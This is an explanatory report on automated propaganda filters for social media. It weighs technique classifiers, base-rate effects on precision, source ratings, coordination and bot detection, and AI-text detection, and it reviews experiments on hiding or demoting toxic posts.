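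For social media, the closest test is a 2025 competition using posts from Telegram, a messaging service whose public channels are a major source of news in Ukraine. *The UNLP 2025 Shared Task on Detecting Social Media Manipulation* (Kyslyi, Romanyshyn and Sydorskyi, 2025) describes 9,557 posts in Ukrainian and Russian that media experts had labelled for ten manipulation techniques. The winning team scored 0.641 at finding manipulative passages and 0.494 at naming the techniques in a post. Journalists, editors and analysts helped choose the list of techniques, and one question they faced was which manipulations might be acceptable during the active phase of the war. A classifier trained on these posts would therefore reflect a wartime judgment about what counts as manipulation, which might not suit readers in another country.

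### Propasafe-Hybrid, step by step

Some tools combine a small trained model with a large general one. *Propasafe-Hybrid* (Kimmeth, Roy and Sharma, 2026) describes one that extends an earlier program, Propasafe, which ran entirely on the user's machine but gave only a yes or no for each sentence.

1. The program downloads a news article, removes menus, advertisements and captions, and splits the text into sentences, up to a limit of 400.
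2. A BERT model on the user's machine gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1.
3. Sentences that score below 0.50 go no further. The program highlights those between 0.50 and 0.75 in yellow and those above 0.75 in red.
4. The program sends the highlighted sentences to a large model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with definitions of the techniques.
5. The large model returns the name of a technique and a short explanation. The program discards any name that isn't on its list of 17.

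Suppose the Ohio caption appeared in an article. The system might score "Traitors in the statehouse sold our water to Big Tech" at 0.9, mark it red and send it to the large model, which would label it name calling. "The whole town is against it" might score only 0.4. The system would then leave it unmarked and not send it to the large model, which might have recognised the bandwagon appeal.

The screening saves money and keeps most of the text private, because only five to eight sentences of a typical 40-sentence article go to OpenAI. But the large model can't correct the small one's mistakes. It never receives the sentences that the small model missed, and if it finds no technique in a highlighted sentence, the highlight stays and the explanation is left blank. Kimmeth and colleagues did this on purpose, so that an unclear answer from the large model would never suppress a warning. That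 is defensible for a tool that highlights text, but a tool that hides posts would do better to require both models to flag a sentence, which would lower recall but should remove some false positives.

The small model has an F1 of about 0.71 on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. There is no score for the two models together, and the developers have not yet tested the tool on users.

### An article is not a post

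Vigil can look for these techniques with simple pattern matching or with a language model. The precision of 0.626 and F1 of 0.533 belong to the language-model detector. Solving the formula for F1 gives its recall, with P for precision and R for recall:

R = (F1 × P) / (2P − F1) = (0.533 × 0.626) / (1.252 − 0.533) ≈ 0.46.

Kang and colleagues got an F1 of 0.581 with a prompt that asked only for the techniques. The score fell when they switched to the prompt the extension uses, which also asks for the exact words and an explanation.

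These figures describe sets of techniques in whole news articles, so they are a poor guide to single posts. If an article has loaded language only in its second paragraph but the detector reports it in the ninth, the test counts this as a success because the technique does occur in the article, even though a reader of the ninth paragraph would see a false alarm.

Posts are also shorter than the articles in the corpus. An article runs to about 900 words, which gives a detector many chances to find each technique, while a post may be a single sentence with no context. Most of the articles also come from outlets with a reputation for propaganda, so the test gives little indication of how often Vigil would flag the ordinary posts that make up most of a feed, such as those about a holiday or a football match.

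### When propaganda is rare

Precision falls when propaganda is rare, as it did in the invented feed of 1,000 posts, and higher recall doesn't prevent this. In another invented feed, 1% of 10,000 posts are propaganda. A filter catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts, which would be a better performance than most of the published scores suggest.

- Of the 100 propaganda posts, it hides 90.
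- Of the 9,900 legitimate posts, it hides 495.
- Of the 585 posts it hides, 90 are propaganda, or 15%.

At a base rate of 7%, the same filter would hide 630 propaganda posts and 465 others, so 58% of what it hid would be propaganda. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the false positive rate is the share of legitimate posts that the filter flags.

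Test collections contain far more propaganda than most feeds probably do. Annotators judged about 68% of the Ukrainian Telegram posts to be manipulative. The invented filter would have a precision of 97% on a collection like that, so its developers could honestly report that result and still release a product that was wrong about most of the posts it hid.

Raising the threshold helps, at a cost. The figures below are also invented, and again assume 100 propaganda posts among 10,000.

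| Threshold | Propaganda hidden | Propaganda missed | Legitimate posts hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

Even at the high threshold, nearly half of the hidden posts are legitimate. To reach 90% precision while still catching 60 propaganda posts, the filter could hide only about seven of the 9,900 legitimate ones, or roughly one in 1,400.

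A filter's false positive rate also depends on who is writing. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), researchers ran a detector on articles by three language models, some meant as propaganda and some not. It caught 99% of the propaganda by GPT-4o and Mistral 3, and 77% of that by Llama 3.1. It wrongly flagged none of GPT-4o's ordinary articles but 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's, apparently because those two models used more rhetorical techniques even in ordinary writing. People presumably differ in the same way. If 100 of 10,000 posts were propaganda, a filter with the Mistral figures would hide 99 of them and about 2,400 other posts.

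Developers can also set a separate threshold for each technique, as the leading teams in the Telegram competition did. A filter could then hide a post for a clear case of one technique but require a much higher score for another that it often misidentifies. But no threshold can distinguish the real Ohio mother from the foreign contractor when their captions are identical.

### Anger, quotation and satire

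In many false positives of this kind, the filter correctly identifies the technique. "Traitors" is name calling, whoever types it. The filter goes wrong when it treats a persuasive phrase as evidence of propaganda. Some datasets label texts on the same basis. In the collection by Kmainasi and colleagues, a text counts as propagandistic if it contains at least one marked technique, even a single insult.

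Loaded language is both the most common label and the one that classifiers find most easily. A filter that works best on emotional wording will most affect people with good reason to be angry, such as those who have lost their water supply or whose city is under bombardment, because they don't usually write in neutral terms.

Quotation causes a different problem. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus labels the passage "BUILD THE WALL!" as "slogans", although it comes from a sentence reporting a tweet by Donald Trump. The label fits the words, but a classifier trained on such examples has no basis for distinguishing reporting a slogan from chanting it. It could flag both a cartoon's caption and a headline such as "Foreign contractor behind 'traitors' cartoon, investigators say", and the filter would then hide the report exposing the propaganda along with the propaganda itself.

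The definitions of propaganda techniques also cover admired speech. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream". This isn't a problem for a researcher cataloguing rhetoric, but it should worry anyone who plans to hide posts because of the label.

Satire is hard for software because it borrows the style of its target. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic genre classifier on articles from five propaganda sites that appeared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The classifier labelled more than 90% of them opinion or satire. Human readers had labelled fewer than 5% of similar articles satirical, using the word to mean that the writer intended to make people laugh. The software was evidently responding to a style that propaganda, opinion columns and satire share, so a propaganda filter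 could easily mistake satire for propaganda.

Kmainasi and colleagues warn that people could use systems like theirs to suppress satire and legitimate criticism. They recommend using these systems to assist trained human reviewers, but a browser extension that hides posts automatically has no such reviewer.

### Propaganda in calm, true sentences

The opposite failure, failing to catch propaganda, is harder to notice because the reader sees no flag. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus and the 2020 competition both left out card stacking, the selective use of facts, because annotators would have had to compare each article with outside sources. A filter that passed the contractor's three accurate sentences about water use would therefore lose no marks in these tests.

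This is a serious gap because much propaganda is fairly sober. Faye and colleagues report that people who labelled French articles from the propaganda sites called about 60% of them descriptive and at most 30% false. The sites mix slanted messages with factual reports to resemble ordinary news.

Annotators for the Ukrainian competition did mark 1,280 posts for "cherry picking", the selective use of evidence, which shows that experts who follow a subject closely can recognise the technique, or at least believe they can. A classifier trained on those posts may learn their typical wording, but it cannot detect what a new post has omitted. A large language model has a better chance, because its training data might cover a famous battle that a war bulletin ignored, but that data is unlikely to include the terms of a water contract that an Ohio county signed last week.

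### New outlets and new subjects

A classifier can also score well for the wrong reasons. Before their 2026 study, Faye and colleagues had trained a language model to separate English articles on the propaganda sites from articles in established newspapers, and it was right 99.7% of the time. A much cruder method based on word frequencies was right 98.5% of the time. They took this as a warning because all the propaganda came from five sites, so a model could succeed by learning the habits of those sites rather than features of propaganda in general.

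To address this, they trained the classifier on some outlets and tested it on others, and gave it information about each article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques as well as its words. With the extra information, it performed better than a comparable classifier that used the text alone. The extra information also makes its decisions easier to explain, since the researchers can check which feature influenced a score.

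The older corpus has a similar weakness, because one website, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 of its 372 articles from propagandistic outlets. In the 2020 competition, the team that ranked first on the practice articles, with an F1 of 0.53, fell to twenty-fifth on the hidden ones, with 0.36, although both sets came from the same outlets. A filter on a real feed faces a much bigger change in material. The SemEval articles date from mid-2017 to early 2019, long before people were posting cartoons about AI data centres.

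More training data doesn't always solve this. When Kmainasi and colleagues greatly enlarged their English collection and trained a model only to answer yes or no, its score on the new test rose from 0.582 to 0.711, but its score on the older English test fell from 0.641 to 0.593. Training the model on several related tasks in English and Arabic improved both scores. Training on English alone made the model worse in Arabic than it had been with no training, although training on Arabic helped it in English.

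The Telegram results need the same caution. Kyslyi and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test posts could come from the same channels and weeks. They suggest that future competitions should train on earlier posts and test on later ones from different channels, which is how filters have to work every day. The winning scores would probably have been lower under those rules.

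## Can a filter judge the source, the coordination or the origin of a post instead?

Yes, and software judges some of these things more accurately than it judges wording. A filter can look up who published an article, check whether accounts are acting together, test whether a machine made the post, or compare the text with press releases. These methods can catch propaganda written in calm, true sentences, which classifiers that look for propaganda techniques miss. But each method measures something that only sometimes goes with propaganda.

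### Rating the source

When a post links to a news site, a filter can look the site up in a list. An American company called NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100, and its browser extension shows an icon with the score beside links in search results and social media feeds. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine tests:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
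| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

A site gets all the points for a criterion or none, and a site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. An analyst investigates the site and asks the publisher to comment on any criterion it seems likely to fail. Senior editors and both chief executives then review the result.

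A site that failed only NewsGuard's two most heavily weighted tests would still score 60, which NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions". In practice it would probably fail the corrections test too and drop to 47.5. An advocacy group that is open about its mission automatically gets the points for separating news from opinion, and NewsGuard doesn't mark anyone down for their views. That seems fair in a measure of reliability, but a lot of propaganda is open about its sponsor.

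Some of the tests also depend on where the raters set the threshold for failing. NewsGuard once failed the Daily Mail's website for false content and deceptive headlines. After a Mail executive objected, NewsGuard accepted that a few overstated headlines had to be weighed against the number of stories the site published. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, NewsGuard wrote, "We made a mistake and have changed the rating."

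Still, professional raters mostly agree with one another. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's scores. They attribute the low scores of small, highly partisan sites to a lack of editorial practices and transparency. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses scores for 11,520 sites that other researchers had made by combining six sets of ratings. Language models are a poor substitute for human raters so far. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), every model tested mislabelled reliable sites as unreliable much more often when the sites leaned right than when they were in the centre or on the left.

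A site's rating is weak evidence about any one article. If an outlet published 200 articles a week and four were seriously misleading on important subjects, a low score would be reasonable, because regular readers would eventually encounter a falsehood. But a filter that hid every link to the site would hide the 196 acceptable articles along with the four misleading ones. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) acknowledges that rating individual articles would be better, but uses site ratings because nobody can rate tens of thousands of articles by hand.

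Source lists also miss most of what people post. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that 8.7% of posts contained a link, and that NewsGuard had a score for 16% of those, or about 1.4% of all posts. The Ohio cartoon has no link, so a source list could not rate it.

### Finding accounts that act together

If thirty accounts post the Ohio cartoon within an hour, the pattern may reveal a campaign that no single post would. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) set out a general method for finding such patterns. They assume that real users act fairly independently, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination.

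1. Choose a trace that a campaign might leave, such as shared links, images, hashtags or posting times.
2. Record which accounts left which traces.
3. Connect accounts whose traces are unusually similar, and drop the weak connections.
4. Pick out the clusters that remain and inspect them by hand.

Pacheco and colleagues reduced each image to 384 numbers describing its colours, so that copies would still match after slight cropping or recolouring. They also looked for accounts that passed usernames to one another. One group of six had swapped names such as @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to raise money from both sides.

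Two people who share a popular meme are probably not conspiring, so detectors give more weight to rare items. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the weight

ln(1 + N/n),

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, an image that 500 of them posted gets a weight of 1.1, and one that only five posted gets 5.3.

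Busy accounts also overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues account for this by simulating pairs of accounts that are as active as the real ones but pick items at random, then counting how often a simulated pair is at least as similar as the real pair. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74 out of 1. Fewer than 1% of simulated pairs were at least as similar as the quieter pair, but more than 90% were at least as similar as the busier pair, so chance could explain the busier pair's similarity.

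These methods work very well on some campaigns and not at all on others. Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random campaign account above a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The best version of Silva and colleagues' method averaged about 0.75 over nine operations on Twitter, but it ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. These scores exclude accounts that had shared too little to compare, which were about half of the known campaign accounts by the paper's counts.

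*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) reports a median AUC of only 0.56 on a wider set of 26 campaigns. Adding the name of the app that sent each tweet raised it to 0.64. Some operators had disguised their apps with names like "Twitter for I phone 0". X has since stopped giving outsiders this information, though the company presumably still has it.

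### Why AI personas weaken the signal

Anyone with a language model can easily avoid leaving most of these traces. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested this by inserting fictional AI-written campaigns into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in the Middle East. Because they had made the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

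| The detector looks for | AUC on a careless campaign | AUC once the operator adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53, when each channel rewords the message |
| Posts at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54, when posts are spread over six hours |
| The same link | 1.00 | About chance, when posts have no link |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94, when each channel posts one vague claim a day |

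The AUC in the last row makes the detector look better than it is. When each channel posted one vague claim a day in its own voice, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign. To catch 80% of that campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the innocent channels.

Those errors affected some groups of channels more than others. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared words instead of meaning, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the first two weeks of the June 2025 war. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact figures mean little, but the same error can affect any channels that relay the same agencies or repeat the same officials, because they resemble a campaign even if nobody is coordinating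 them.

Real grassroots campaigns also coordinate. An environmental group in Ohio might send the cartoon to thirty members and ask them all to post it at 7 p.m. The detector would correctly report coordination, but the filter would be wrong to treat the members as fakes. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties, and notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but little success in telling whether it is authentic. Schroeder and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, since operators can train AI swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

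### Bots

Bot detectors examine one account at a time, using features such as how often it posts and how its follower count grows. The best known is Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts. *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested its scores over three months on 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. It found the scores imprecise, especially for accounts in German.

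Published accuracy figures tend to overstate how well these tools work. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes this to random sampling, because a randomly chosen human is usually easy to distinguish from a bot. It recommends testing detectors on innocent people who post as often as bots do.

People aren't much better at spotting bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a mock social network where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots that had learned to avoid detection. The F1 score for spotting them was about 0.45 among men and 0.44 among women. Combining people's reports with software predictions worked better than either alone. But only 86 participants were active, and the share of bots was high, at about a quarter of the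 accounts.

Even a perfect bot detector couldn't show whether "Ohio Mom of 3" is a fake persona, because it detects only automation. It would miss a contractor who types the posts by hand and flag an account that automatically posts flood warnings. Pacheco and colleagues found campaigns in which automated accounts and humans probably worked together.

### Detecting AI-written text

AI detectors have become very accurate on long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a document and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human text.

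These figures are good enough that most flagged items would be AI-written even when AI-written items are rare. In a feed of 10,000 items with 100 written by AI, a detector like Gemini would catch 97 and wrongly flag about one of the other 9,900. Newer material may be harder to classify. Gemini flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written. If all of those articles were human-written, the same rate would produce about 50 false positives in this feed instead of one.

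However, the documents averaged 751 words and the Ohio caption has 18. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that the statistics of human writing vary more in short samples. A detector threshold that gives 1% false positives on 200-token passages can therefore give a far higher rate on 20-token passages. The paper proposes that detectors sometimes return "not enough text", which would be the right result for a great many posts.

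In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested several detectors of AI-written text on short posts about disasters. Their AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms low, the best detector caught 3.6% of the AI-written posts. Training a detector on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but much of the gain seems to have come from superficial features that an operator could easily change, such as hashtags, punctuation and length.

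Stronger models may be able to infer more from short posts. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the Reddit account behind 69% of comments by very active users, without a list of candidates. If I were building a filter, this would worry me more than reassure me, because a model that can identify a contractor paid to post propaganda can unmask a whistleblower just as easily.

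### Deepfakes, watermarks and credentials

Deepfake detectors are classifiers that learn the visual or acoustic traces that image, video and voice generators leave. They tend to do worse on files from generators that weren't in their training data, and on files that a platform has compressed.

Watermarks avoid the need to guess whether a model wrote a post. The generator adds a hidden statistical pattern to its output, and a matching program later checks for it. Zhou and Zhan point out that this requires the company behind the model to cooperate, and that editing or paraphrasing can weaken the mark. A propagandist can also choose an open model that adds no watermark.

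Content credentials are a signed record attached to a file. The camera or editing program records how it made or changed the picture, computes a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone later alters the picture but not the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The record could expose the misdated flood photograph, which an AI detector would pass. But a screenshot doesn't carry over the record, and most pictures posted honestly never had one, so a filter can't treat missing credentials as a sign of deception.

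Some extensions rely on the platform's own labels. Weedout, a $1.99 extension for Apple's Safari browser, hides videos that YouTube labels "Made with AI". In *Weedout for YouTube*, Mandrysz (2026) promises "no guessing, no heuristics, no false accusations" and says that unlabelled AI videos are out of scope for now. The extension is therefore only as accurate as YouTube's labels, and people who want to deceive viewers have the least reason to declare that they used AI.

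Country Filter for X uses a different label, the country or region where X says an account is based. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, *Country Filter for X (Twitter)*, it hides posts from chosen countries in recommended feeds, except those from accounts the user follows. It had 106 users in November 2026. If X places "Ohio Mom of 3" in South Asia, her location is better evidence against her than anything in the caption. But to hide her this way, a user has to hide nearly everyone else in South Asia too. A foreign operator may also be able to fake a location with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country. An add-on listed by Firefox Browser Add-ons marks accounts whose location data seems inaccurate because of a VPN.

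All of this shows how or where someone made a post, not whether the post is manipulative. Zhou and Zhan point out that a person can start a false rumour, an AI system can accurately repeat an official warning, and a disaster victim may use a language model to translate a call for help. A filter that hid AI-written posts would hide the warning and the call for help but leave the rumour visible.

### Matching news against press releases

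The methods above mostly miss ordinary public relations, because a real company sends a release under its own name and a real newspaper prints it, a practice critics call "churnalism". If this deceives readers, it is because they take the company's words for reporting.

The Media Standards Trust, a British charity, launched Churnalism.com in 2011. Readers pasted in a news article, and the site showed how much of it matched a press release in its database. The Sunlight Foundation, an American group that campaigned for open government, released a version for the United States in 2013, with a browser extension that checked articles as people read them.

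These tools look for runs of text that appear in both documents. Suppose the company behind the Ohio data centre issues a press release saying the site "will use less water than a golf course", and a local paper runs a 304-word story about it. The story contains 300 overlapping runs of five words. If 210 of them also appear in the release, the match is 70%, and a filter could show the reader the two texts side by side.

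The method detects copying precisely but is easy to defeat. If the reporter, or a language model, changes every fifth word, no run of five matching words remains and the match falls to zero, although 80% of the words are the same. The Telegram experiment gives some idea of how much a looser comparison would recover. A detector that compared the words and word pairs in two posts had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on reworded messages that mentioned a distinctive name, and 0.74 to 0.80 on vaguer ones. Those messages came from political campaigns, not press releases, but press releases usually contain many distinctive names. Independent reporting on the same company does too, so I would expect it to cause most of the false positives.

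A high match doesn't prove that anything improper happened. Newspapers rightly copy product recalls and flood warnings word for word, and a story may quote a release at length to criticise it. The tool can only match releases in its database, so it misses private briefings and most lobbying.

### Undisclosed advertising

A filter may have no original to compare with an undisclosed advertisement, because the post lacks only a statement that somebody paid for it. Software can check posts without a "sponsored" label for commercial traces, such as discount codes or links that earn the author a commission. This will miss a paid opinion about water policy, which doesn't promote a product, and may flag a happy customer who shares a discount code without being paid.

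NewsGuard's analysts check for hidden advertising by hand. A site fails this check if it runs paid articles without saying so, or uses a vague label such as "From Our Partners". But the check is worth only 7.5 points, so a site that sold its news pages to a public relations firm and passed everything else would score 92.5 and count as "Generally Credible". A filter that relied on the total score would let all of those articles through, so it would do better to use the result of the advertising check.

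Coordination can also reveal a paid campaign. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025), a search for accounts that posted in sync found what looked like a marketing campaign. It also found a group appealing for donations to families in Gaza, with reused profile pictures and swapped usernames. The researchers thought the appeals were probably deceptive, though they couldn't have concluded that from timing alone.

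The strongest evidence of payment is usually in invoices and contracts, which filters have no access to. OpenAI connected the comments about Philippine politics to a marketing company, presumably because it could see who was using its models.

### Combining the signals

A filter that flags a post only when several signals all point to propaganda can be much more precise than one that relies on a single signal. The figures below use the same invented feed of 10,000 posts, 100 of them propaganda. The wording filter catches 90% of the propaganda, the coordination detector catches 60%, and a check on the account's location catches 50%. Each has a 5% false positive rate.

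| Signals required | Propaganda flagged | Legitimate posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Wording and coordination | 54 | 25 | 68% |
| Wording, coordination and location | 27 | 1 | 96% |

The gain in precision comes with a large loss of recall, and it depends on the signals' errors being independent, which they often aren't. People who are angry about their water also organise, so a legitimate post can both have angry wording and look coordinated. If 40% of the legitimate posts with angry wording came from real local campaigns that set off the coordination detector, the second row would contain 198 legitimate posts instead of 25, and precision would be 21%.

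Detectors do sometimes make independent errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly a mistake. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both to agree would therefore remove most false positives of that kind. Silva and colleagues similarly multiply the evidence from retweets, hashtags and links, but they warn against reading the result as a probability because these traces are not independent.

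A filter could also present the evidence from each signal separately. Under the Ohio cartoon, it might show that thirty accounts posted the same picture within an hour, that X lists the author as based in another country, and that the file's credentials name an image generator. Each statement is narrower than "propaganda" and easier to check, and none requires a judgment about anyone's intentions.

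## What happens to people when posts are hidden or moved down?

People who see fewer hostile posts tend to write less hostile posts and to feel slightly warmer towards the other political party. They also spend less time on some platforms. But in one experiment, people became more anxious, depressed and lonely when a filter removed toxic posts without telling them. The filters in this research screened for toxicity or political hostility, not propaganda, so not all of the results apply to propaganda filters.

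### Four experiments on real feeds

In all four experiments, volunteers installed a browser extension, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an altered feed or a comparison group.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, comments and replies and see whether people would use social media less. The classifier they used estimates the share of human annotators who would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, so it could hide a post that almost seven in ten annotators would not call toxic.

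Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, moved posts instead of hiding them. A language model checked each political post on X for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. A browser extension moved these posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. *Science* published the work in 2025.

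*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of ranking a feed. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another did the same and moved down insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that defy party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets.

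Finally, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) also tested hiding toxic posts, but measured anxiety and depression. Because the same researcher led both hiding studies, this section calls them the engagement experiment and the mental-health experiment.

| | Engagement experiment | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues | Mental-health experiment |
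|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Facebook, Twitter, YouTube | X | Facebook, Reddit, X | Facebook, Reddit, X |
| Dates | 2022 | Summer 2024 | September 2024 to February 2025 | 2024 and 2025 |
| People analysed | 742 | 1,256 | 9,386 | 664 |
| Length | Six weeks, after a two-week baseline | Seven days, after a three-day baseline | Six months | Six weeks, with a follow-up survey at twelve |
| Threshold | Toxicity score above 0.3 | Four of eight signs of hostility | None; posts ranked or replaced | Toxicity score above 0.33 |
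| Flagged posts | Hidden | Moved down, or added | Moved, or replaced | Hidden |

Participants in the engagement experiment came mostly through advertisements aimed at Americans, and all the other participants were in the United States. The extensions worked only on computers, so participants still saw unfiltered feeds on their phones.

### Time and advertising

In the engagement experiment, the extension hid 6.6% of the posts and comments that the platforms sent. Participants then spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%, and 0.6 fewer on YouTube, a drop of 7%. Their time on Twitter didn't clearly change, although they opened it less often.

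Advertising fell more sharply. Facebook served these users 2.3 fewer advertisements a day, or 27% below average, and Twitter served about 6% fewer, though the Twitter result could easily be due to chance. The count includes any advertisements that the extension hid, so the drop comes from people scrolling less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues put the price of a thousand Facebook advertisements in 2022 at $6.72, which makes the loss about 1.5 cents per person per day. That is a small amount per user, but a company that expects to lose a quarter of its advertising views on computers has a reason not to offer the filter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues first posted the paper in 2022, and the May 2026 revision reports the same main effects.

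Toxic posts seem to hold attention partly by making people curious. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. They didn't necessarily enjoy it, as there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. But people who keep reading arguments they find unpleasant still count as engaged users and see the advertisements.

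Filtering conflicts with revenue more on some platforms than on others. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, number of visits, likes or reposts, though the effects on likes and reposts were in the expected direction. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. If outside researchers can increase the time people spend on X while making the feed less divisive, X's own ranking probably wasn't maximizing that time.

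The largest drop in use came from replacing personalised feeds rather than hiding posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes a study with an Indian video platform that gave 2 million users randomly chosen posts instead of their personalised feeds. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts aimed at minorities, but spent 35% less time on the platform. A random feed is worse in many ways unrelated to toxicity, so the result is a poor guide to how much hiding posts would reduce use. It does help to explain why companies resist proposals to switch off personalisation.

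### Where the lost time goes

People in the engagement experiment spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social media and messaging sites where the extension hid nothing. Nearly all of the increase was on social media sites, including Reddit. It roughly matches the drop in their time on Facebook and YouTube, so they may hardly have reduced their total time on social media.

Kalra found a similar pattern in India. The users who had watched the most toxic posts before the experiment cut their viewing by 23%, the biggest fall of any group, and said in a survey that they were spending more time on other platforms. If only one platform filters posts, it may therefore lose the users it most wants to change, and the harm may move to its competitors.

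Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) argue in *Toxic Content and Engagement* that regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces. The browser experiments only partly support this. People did move to other sites, but in the mental-health paper the extra time didn't go to sites classed as more toxic, and participants didn't report moving from their computers to their unfiltered phones.

A propaganda filter on X doesn't hide the same Ohio cartoon on Reddit. If people then spend less time on X and more on Reddit, they may see just as much propaganda.

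### What people write and how they see opponents

In the engagement experiment, the posts and comments that participants wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, with no clear effect on YouTube. The extension never hid people's own writing, so the drop reflects a real change in behaviour. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues call toxicity contagious, though part of the drop may simply be because people can't reply in kind to insults they never see.

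The Indian results are less encouraging. Users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but mostly because they saw fewer. When they did see one, they were 18% more likely to share it. Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% cuts sharing of them by only 0.16%. The two studies measured different behaviours. People often write angry replies on impulse, while passing on a video may reflect a settled taste, so a filter probably has more influence on angry replies.

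Feelings about the other party also changed when Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. After a week, participants rated people in the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Participants who saw extra hostile posts rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Because feelings moved in both directions, the two results together are better evidence that the posts caused the change than either is alone. The warming estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

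Stray and colleagues found a similar effect over a much longer period. Averaged across their five algorithms, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The change is small, but they estimate that it undoes about two and a half years of growing hostility in the United States.

Two algorithms had statistically significant effects on their own. One added news, and the other moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down. Moving constructive posts up without moving toxic ones down had no significant effect, though the difference between those two versions was small enough to be due to chance. A filter may therefore be able to reduce hostility without removing anything, if the content it adds is good enough.

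These experiments could underestimate the effect of a filter run by the platform. They changed what only a few thousand people saw, so writers and politicians had no reason to notice. If X moved hostile posts down for everybody, people who write for attention would have less reason to write them.

### More anxious and more lonely

It would be natural to expect people to feel better once the abuse was gone. In the mental-health experiment they felt worse.

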